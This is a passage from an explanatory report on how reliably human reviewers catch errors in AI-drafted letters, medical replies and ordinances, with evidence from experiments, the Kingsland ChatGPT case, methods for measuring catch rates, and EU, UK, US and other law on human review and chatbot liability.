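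Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group accepted more wrong figures, probably because accepting a figure was less work than correcting it, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared after adjusting for workers' characteristics.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the service. If wrongly rejecting a good letter wastes two minutes but approving a bad one leads to someone losing their home, the same accuracy can result in very different amounts of harm.

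Beck and colleagues also offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no consistent effect, perhaps because the bonus was too small or because the workers were already doing their best.

Some of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The more sceptical among them accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers measured attitudes but didn't change them, so this doesn't prove that making someone more sceptical would improve their checking. The workers were not experts, and none did the task without AI suggestions for comparison.

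### Where reviewers do better

Human editing can remove most errors. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of tools that write medical notes from speech, cites an older result in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. This is far better than the physicians did with AI-written replies.

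Clinicians also reject many wrong software readings of electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In a study cited by *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a quarter of the software's wrong diagnoses of a heart-rhythm disorder. In 10% of cases, the wrong diagnosis led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Many health workers don't trust AI drafts enough to use them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. A wider review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, reports that clinicians in real-world pilots used few drafts and almost always had to edit them before sending.

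These figures show that reviewers are willing to reject AI drafts, but not whether they reject the right ones. The New York staff preferred concise drafts, so they may have discarded accurate ones for being too long. A reviewer who discards four out of five drafts can also miss a serious error in the one they keep.

### Why catch rates differ so much

| Errors | Share caught or overruled | What the reviewer could check against |
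|---|---|---|
| Mistyped emissions figures | 82% | The table, on the same screen |
| Emissions figures from the wrong year or category | About 77% | The table, on the same screen |
| Emissions figures that broke the task's rules | 31% | The table and a summary of the rules |
| Wrong heart-rhythm diagnoses | About 75% | The heart recording |
| Faulty replies to patients | About 33% | The patient's message |
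| Wrong mammogram ratings, very experienced radiologists | 45.5% | The mammogram |
| Wrong mammogram ratings, inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% | The mammogram |

Seeing the source helps reviewers most when they only have to check a detail against it. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study could usually tell when a figure differed from the one in the table. They did much worse when they had to work out which emissions counted, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Similarly, a benefits adviser may easily spot a wrong amount but miss that the rule doesn't apply to this client.

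The mammogram results suggest that expertise helps with these harder judgements. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that, in a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, the odds of automation bias were 91% lower among those at the higher of two training levels. The effect is large but the group was small, so the result needs confirmation.

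Omissions are particularly hard to catch because a reviewer has to remember the conversation to notice them, whereas an invented sentence can be questioned as it is read. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI-written medical notes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript, while 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were invented. Omissions don't fully explain why reviewers miss errors, though, since most physicians in the patient-message experiment also missed the misspelt medicine.

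Serious errors can be rare. In the same figures, about 44% of the invented sentences could have caused major harm, so a reviewer would read roughly 155 sentences for every one that dangerous. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If nearly two-thirds of speech-recognition notes contained a significant error, someone editing them would have more reason to stay alert.

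This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of rarity. Beck and colleagues came closest by making the first three figures either all right or all wrong, which had no clear effect on how people judged the next seven. But the task was too short to show what happens to someone who has approved 200 good letters in a row. Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they should be in a working service. Four of the 18 patient replies were faulty, as were 12 of the last 40 mammogram ratings. If rarity does make reviewers less careful, catch rates in real services could be lower.

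Time also matters, but spending longer doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between workers, slower workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. In a simulation described by O'Kane and colleagues, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-written note, so an organisation that allows one minute for similar work probably won't get an equally thorough review.

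### What the Kingsland records show

Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, a US city of about 20,000 people in Georgia, used ChatGPT to write local laws, known as ordinances. When the news site Transformer asked more than 120 local governments for records of chatbot sessions involved in making laws, Spell supplied an entire account history of 1,974 sessions. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes how he gave ChatGPT data centre rules proposed in another county and asked it to turn them into a Kingsland ordinance. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later, the council passed the ordinance by three votes to none.

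Spell told reporter Steven Hsieh that people review every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) reports that the council approved an anti-discrimination policy four days after ChatGPT wrote it from a single prompt. Only the contact details had changed. Nobody told the council before its votes that AI had written the texts.

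*Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026) describes a session of about three minutes in October 2025. ChatGPT drafted an ordinance to stop dirty water flowing back into pipes and offered to expand it. Spell accepted 40 seconds later, enough time to read perhaps 160 words. ChatGPT then added a fee schedule and a guide for staff and customers, and the city adopted the rules almost word for word.

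The length of a session doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing the result. Spell or a colleague could have read the text elsewhere, and there were almost three months to check the data centre ordinance. Someone may also have read an unchanged text carefully and found nothing wrong with it.

The errors that remained are better evidence. In *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, Downing (2026) reports that the ordinance referred to a zoning district the city apparently doesn't have. The city's water superintendent did not recognise one of the water fees ChatGPT had written and called another a mistake. When Hsieh asked about the wording of another resolution, Spell suggested asking GPT where it came from. If there was a review, it missed these errors and did not establish the reason for every rule. The council later rescinded the data centre ordinance.

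The records can't show what share of errors the staff caught, because nobody knows how many errors the drafts contained or how many the staff removed. They also can't show how common this is elsewhere. Kingsland may have been unusually careless, or it may just have been more willing than others to share its records. Laws drafted entirely by people also contain errors.

AI Governance Institute recommends that reviewers leave at least one edit, comment or sign-off on every AI-drafted document, and that organisations keep the evidence. This would show that someone had opened the document, but reviewers can edit a draft without finding its errors, as happened with the physicians who edited faulty replies without correcting them.

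### Helping reviewers see the problem

A reviewer can decide what an answer should contain before reading the draft. An adviser checking a debt letter, for instance, might write down the most urgent debt, the date of a court hearing and the next step, then look for each in the letter. This could make omissions easier to find, but none of the experiments described here tested it, so its effect on the catch rate is uncertain. The list also takes time to write, and if it takes as long as writing the letter, the tool saves no time.

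People who form an independent opinion may still combine it poorly with the AI's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but additional contextual information did. A supervisor checking benefits advice might therefore gain more from the client's case notes than from another model's output.

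Placing source passages beside the draft should also help, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The paper also reports that AI-generated explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation may come from the same model that made the mistake, whereas a source such as the official guidance on winter fuel payments exists independently of the tool.

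Giving reviewers clear evidence isn't always enough. Goulas and colleagues gave teachers a list showing which answers were right, and the AI label still affected the scores they gave. A service could also ask the reviewer to confirm each important claim separately, with the relevant passage next to it, but reviewers may learn to tick every box without reading.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments that warnings can reduce how far people adopt an AI system's biases. A warning attached to a particular case can also direct attention to the drafts that need it most. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of this idea, in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors.

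Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three models from different families. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly range from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The trial combined two cues, so it can't show which one helped. Also, if all the models behind the traffic light share a misconception, a green light could make the reviewer more confident in a wrong answer.

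### Making it easy to refuse

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge whether an output is correct and another group fix the outputs the first group rejects. They did not test this arrangement, but it follows from their result, because a reviewer who doesn't have to write the correction has less reason to overlook the error. A simpler version is a button that returns a draft without requiring the reviewer to rewrite it.

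Reviewers also need the time and authority to use that button. If a manager expects 30 approvals an hour, rejecting a draft may put the reviewer behind. The New York health workers could write their own replies, and they usually didn't use the drafts. This freedom can save time as well as prevent errors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing an AI's reply than writing their own.

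If reviewers can easily reject drafts, they will probably reject more good ones too, so an organisation should recheck a sample of rejected drafts as well as approved ones. Reviewers who reject many good drafts may need better sources or clearer rules.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

An organisation can measure its own catch rate by planting known errors among the drafts its reviewers check. This resembles the patient-message experiment but takes place during ordinary work. Beck and colleagues recommend that future studies place such tests throughout a task, which would also let researchers adapt the task to how well people are doing.

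Suppose a charity plants an error in 50 of the 2,500 letters its advisers review in a month, and the advisers catch 35 of the planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 56% to 81%. If the advisers also corrected 84 real errors, the letters probably contained about 120 (84 ÷ 0.7), so about 36 reached clients, with a plausible range of 20 to 66.

An approval rate, such as the 80% in the Caddy trial, can't provide this estimate.

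The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the planted errors are. Obvious spelling mistakes would make reviewers look better than they are, so the charity should copy real errors that earlier reviewers missed and that the automatic filter lets through. An adviser would immediately notice a letter about a call they never took, so the charity would have to plant errors in drafts about real calls. A program must then restore the original text before anything goes to a client, even if the adviser approved the altered version.

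Reviewers should know that the charity plants errors, but not where. If they aren't told, the practice could feel like a trap and damage their trust in managers. Knowing about the planted errors may also make reviewers more careful, which is useful, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the charity keeps planting them.

### Adding a second reader

If two reviewers each catch a third of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 56%, because both miss an error four times in nine. In practice, reviewers often miss the same errors, so the second one adds less than this, and nothing if their misses overlap completely. Two workers in Beck and colleagues' study who didn't understand an emissions rule, for example, would probably both accept a figure that broke it.

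A second reader is more useful if they know different things from the first. In Kingsland, a reference to an apparently nonexistent zoning district got past the city manager and the three council members who approved the data centre ordinance. A planning officer might have noticed it at once. The water superintendent's reaction to the fees suggests the same, although judging a fee that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it in a long document.

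The second reader should not see the first reader's decision, because knowing the text was already approved could encourage a hasty approval. Reading separately also makes it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. If one reader finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the simplest estimate is 40 errors in total (30 × 24 ÷ 18). Together the readers found 36, so about four remain. This estimate is too low when readers tend to miss the same errors.

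Having two people read everything doubles the staff time. An organisation could use a second reader only for letters about evictions or court deadlines, where a mistake would be most serious, and for a random sample of the rest.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A filter can decide the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to a person. Na tested this approach with ResponseGuard, the small classifier that judges whether an answer is harmful. Its error rate was 17.2% across all cases and 5.5% on the half it decided itself.

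The filter would make 172 errors in 1,000 cases, about 28 in the 500 it decides and 144 in the 500 doubtful ones that go to staff. Staff would therefore see a filter error in about 29% of the cases they review, compared with 17% in a random selection. If reviewers are less vigilant when errors are rare, this higher rate should help them stay alert.

The method's benefit still depends on how many errors the reviewers correct. If they corrected 80% of the errors in their half of the cases, about 57 of the 172 would remain, compared with about 124 if they corrected only a third. Half of all cases is also far too many to review for a busy chatbot. With 100,000 answers a day, staff would have to read 50,000, so the operator would have to send them a much smaller share and accept more errors from the filter.

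Routing also needs scores that distinguish clear cases from doubtful ones. The reasoning judge that Na tested scored almost every answer close to 0 or 1, so its scores would be a poor guide to which cases need human review. Errors made with high confidence would stay in the half that nobody reads, and reviewers would find them only by checking a random sample of that half.

### Output checkers in secure research centres

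Secure research data centres have long used human review to protect confidential records. Approved researchers analyse the records on a system that the centre controls and can't take their results away until trained staff have checked them. The staff look for details that could identify someone, such as a count based on very few people or two tables that reveal a small group when one is subtracted from the other. They can ask for more information, require changes or refuse to release a result.

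Several features of this arrangement address the weaknesses in the experiments. The checkers look for one kind of fault, have written rules and can ask for the numbers behind a table. Refusing is a normal part of the job, and the researcher has to make the changes. Public AI tools could copy this arrangement for reports produced in batches, where no user is waiting. It would be harder to use for letters, which can go wrong in many more ways. Even a well-designed process can miss errors, so a centre would need planted errors or independent rechecks to know its catch rate.

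### Reducing review in stages

Utah's prescription scheme shows how an organisation might gradually reduce review. The plan calls for prior approval for the first 250 patients and review afterwards for the next 1,000. The value of this approach depends mainly on how much evidence each stage provides.

Suppose doctors review one renewal for each of the first 250 patients and find no serious errors. If they catch every serious error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. If they catch only a third, the limit rises to about 3.6%. After 1,000 reviews with no serious errors found, the limits would be 0.3% and 0.9%.

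An organisation should therefore measure the catch rate before it treats a clean record as proof of safety. It should also decide in advance how many errors would stop the next stage, since managers who are counting on the savings may find reasons to continue. Some tasks can move faster than others. For example, a charity might stop checking routine appointment reminders while advisers continue to read every letter about an eviction.

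Results from one version of a tool may not apply to the next. If the developer changes the model, or the guidance the tool relies on changes, errors that had disappeared may return. The organisation should then go back to checking a larger share of outputs before release until it has new evidence.

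## What human review changes in law

Different laws may apply to an organisation's letters once it stops reading them before sending them. Human review can remove a duty to tell readers that AI wrote a text, and it can determine whether a decision counts as automated. The law will soon require human review for some uses of AI.

### When review removes the need for a label

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires organisations to disclose when AI wrote text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. A reform in July delayed other parts of the Act but left this duty unchanged, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin'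 to Me?* explains.

Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), a text counts as published only if it is available to a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated readers. A report on a water consultation would qualify, but a letter to one person or a chatbot answer shown only to the user who asked would not. However, a different part of Article 50 requires organisations to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system.

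Under the guidelines, someone who knows the subject must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. A spelling check, a written editorial policy or a quick approval isn't enough. The public should also be able to find out easily who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. A civil protection agency can therefore send out an AI-written safety warning without a label if an official has properly reviewed it and the agency takes responsibility for it.

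The order of the checks matters too, because any substantive change that an AI system makes after sign-off cancels the exemption. If a reviewer approves the water report and a language model then rewrites passages to hide people's identities, the report would need a label or another review. It is safer to make those changes first and give the reviewer the final text. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which may interpret the exemption differently.

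California has a similar exemption for health care. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to include a disclaimer and explain how to contact a person. A letter must carry the disclaimer at the top, and an online chat must display it throughout. The message needs neither the disclaimer nor the contact instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" it. The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) still listed the duty as existing law in August 2026.

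The California law doesn't define "read and reviewed" or require a record of the review. Under this law, the faulty replies that physicians read and sent in the patient-message experiment would not have needed a disclaimer. A parent could have received the reply that misidentified a diabetic emergency as a stomach bug, with no sign that AI had written it.

### When review decides whether a decision is automated

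Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Cutting someone's benefits has a legal effect, so the main question for a benefits office is whether the decision was "solely" automated.

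Having a person make the final decision doesn't settle whether the law treats it as automated. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. The company argued that only the lender had made a decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to agree a contract. If a benefits office's staff almost always follow a tool's recommendation, a claimant could argue that the recommendation is itself an automated decision.

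The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically, but they must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, challenge the result and ask for a person to intervene. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

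A decision is solely automated under the new UK rules if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains meaningful involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limitations and have the authority to change the outcome. The review must happen before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved.

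The ICO expects this for every decision. It considers occasional spot checks insufficient because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement.

Carefully reviewing only the most doubtful letters can stop more errors than hurrying through them all. But if the letters decided people's claims, the unread ones would be automated decisions under the ICO's draft. Hurried approval might not count as meaningful involvement either. An organisation could still choose selective review, but it would have to provide the safeguards for automated decisions.

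The ICO's guidance may change before it is final. The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Courts will have to take that code into account in relevant cases, so it will carry more weight than ordinary guidance.

### When the law requires oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

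High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those benefits. A tool that only turns an official's finished decision into a letter may fall outside this category.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for such systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

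Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much by itself, since wrong recommendations still misled the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial.

Under the UK government's AI Playbook, departments should have meaningful human control at the right stages. In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires human oversight when federal agencies use "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must also train the people who operate it and, where appropriate, give those affected access to human review and an appeal. Neither document sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

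### One benefits letter under these rules

Suppose an AI tool at a benefits office reads a claimant's file and drafts a letter reducing her housing support because her adult son has moved in. The son is a student, and under this invented scheme students don't affect the payment. One officer approves the letter in ten seconds without opening the file. Another opens the file, notices that the son is at college and cancels the reduction.

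| Rule | Officer who approves in ten seconds | Officer who checks the file |
|---|---|---|
| EU and California labelling rules | Don't apply, because this is a private letter about benefits | Don't apply |
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Probably an automated decision, so unlawful unless an exception applies | Not solely automated |
| Data (Use and Access) Act (UK) | Probably an automated decision, so the office must provide the safeguards | Meaningful human involvement |
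| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 (EU, from December 2027) | The office may be in breach if the officer lacks the training or authority to oversee the tool | Consistent with the duties, if the system also meets the design rules |

The officer's ten-second approval, given without opening the file, would still be nominal if the son weren't a student and the reduction were correct, because the legal test is about the officer's involvement. For the same reason, an officer who read the file carefully but overlooked the college enrolment would probably pass the test, although the claimant would lose money she was owed.

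The office would need evidence of what the officer did, which is one reason to keep the record the ICO recommends. A ten-second approval looks careless in a log, but the officer might have studied the file that morning.

The tool's role also matters. If an officer had already worked out the payment and used AI only to write the letter, the decision would not be automated, however quickly the officer approved the wording. The letter could still state the wrong amount, and the office might then be held responsible for the mistake.

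### Who answers for a wrong statement

The best-known case is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a dispute over bereavement fares that a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The airline didn't allow claims after purchase and refused to pay.

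Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". According to Business Law Today, the tribunal found the company negligent because it owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Other courts don't have to follow this decision, but Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental step from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools.

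No employee had approved the chatbot's answer or the disputed statements in the later cases described here, so these cases offer only indirect lessons about human review. In a negligence case like Moffatt's, a company could present genuine review as evidence of reasonable care. Nominal approval would be much weaker evidence, and could help the customer by showing that an employee could have stopped the error.

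Reasonable care is not a defence to some claims. In May 2026, a Munich court considered an AI-written overview in Google's search results that said a publisher was known for dubious business practices (LG München I, 2026). The overview connected the publisher with other companies, although none of the linked web pages did. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement and issued a temporary order against repeating most of the disputed claims. Such an order doesn't depend on fault, so Google would probably have faced it even if an employee had carefully reviewed the text.

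Google argued that users could check the links. The judges said this didn't remove Google's liability, and that the overview would be much less useful if people had to check every source. They also thought Google could have compared the overview with its source pages, as a groundedness check does. Google announced an appeal, according to Security Management.

Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result on the same Google feature. The overview had suggested cheaper alternatives to branded perfumes, and the brand's owner claimed that Google was using its trademarks. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the court rejected the claim, partly because the overview closely followed the search results and linked each statement to one of them. The two cases involved different law, but an answer that stays close to its sources may carry less legal risk. In a Hamburg case, a court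 held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for the chatbot's false statement that an association received government money, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

American cases have been less clear. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia over false statements that ChatGPT made about him to a journalist, and lost in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, gives the court's three reasons: a reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the statements as fact, Walters had not shown fault by OpenAI, and he could not show recoverable damages. The first two reasons would probably be harder to rely on if an employee had read and approved the text.

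In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to pursue a claim that Google's Bard chatbot had spread false accusations of sexual assault, as Claims Journal (2026) reports. The ruling doesn't decide whether Google is liable.

A Chinese court took a more lenient view of a chatbot's mistakes. A user, Liang, asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it offered to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue, according to Sixth Tone. He sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. It held that an AI system can't make legally binding promises and that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to speak for the company. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* describes the Chinese approach as based on fault, and stricter about illegal content than about accuracy.

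A public body's advice tool is closer to Air Canada's chatbot, which described the airline's own fares, than to the general chatbot that Liang asked about a campus its provider didn't run. This is because people use the tool to find out that body's own rules. But none of these cases was about a public body, and special rules may limit when someone can claim compensation from one.

### Do these rules reward a signature?

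An organisation can get the legal benefits of human review without showing that its reviewers catch errors. The Commission's guidelines and the ICO's draft describe what a reviewer should do, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a reviewer could follow every instruction and still miss most of the serious mistakes.

Mia Bonta, who proposed a further California bill on AI in health care, has argued that having a human in the loop is "not a panacea". The California Board of Behavioral Sciences quotes her example of a study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they used a biased AI model. Her bill originally required health facilities to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on AI output. The July 2026 version would instead require them to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals can exercise independent judgement.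 That would protect a doctor's freedom to disagree with the tool but wouldn't show how often doctors notice its mistakes.

Human review in name only also seems to be common. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the regulator examined recruitment tools with more than 30 employers and found that the employers often relied on them without effective human oversight.

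The main argument for the rules is that they place responsibility on someone who can act. A claimant who can't argue with a model can ask an officer to reopen her file, and an officer with real authority can restore her payment the same day. The EU's labelling exemption likewise gives readers someone to contact about an error. Regulators can also act against an organisation whose approvals are only nominal, at least where the rules exclude such approvals. A fixed catch rate would be hard to write into law because the measured rate depends so much on which errors the test includes.

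This argument is stronger for decisions about individuals than for labels. A claimant who suspects that nobody read her file can challenge the decision, but a patient in California who receives a reviewed message may never learn that AI wrote it and so have no reason to ask how carefully the doctor checked it.

The argument also fails if the reviewer is responsible for checking the output but has no time to do it. In *Moffatt* and the Munich case, the company had to answer for the error, which gives employers some reason to allow enough time for review. Regulators could give them another reason by asking organisations that rely on human review to plant errors and report how many their staff catch.
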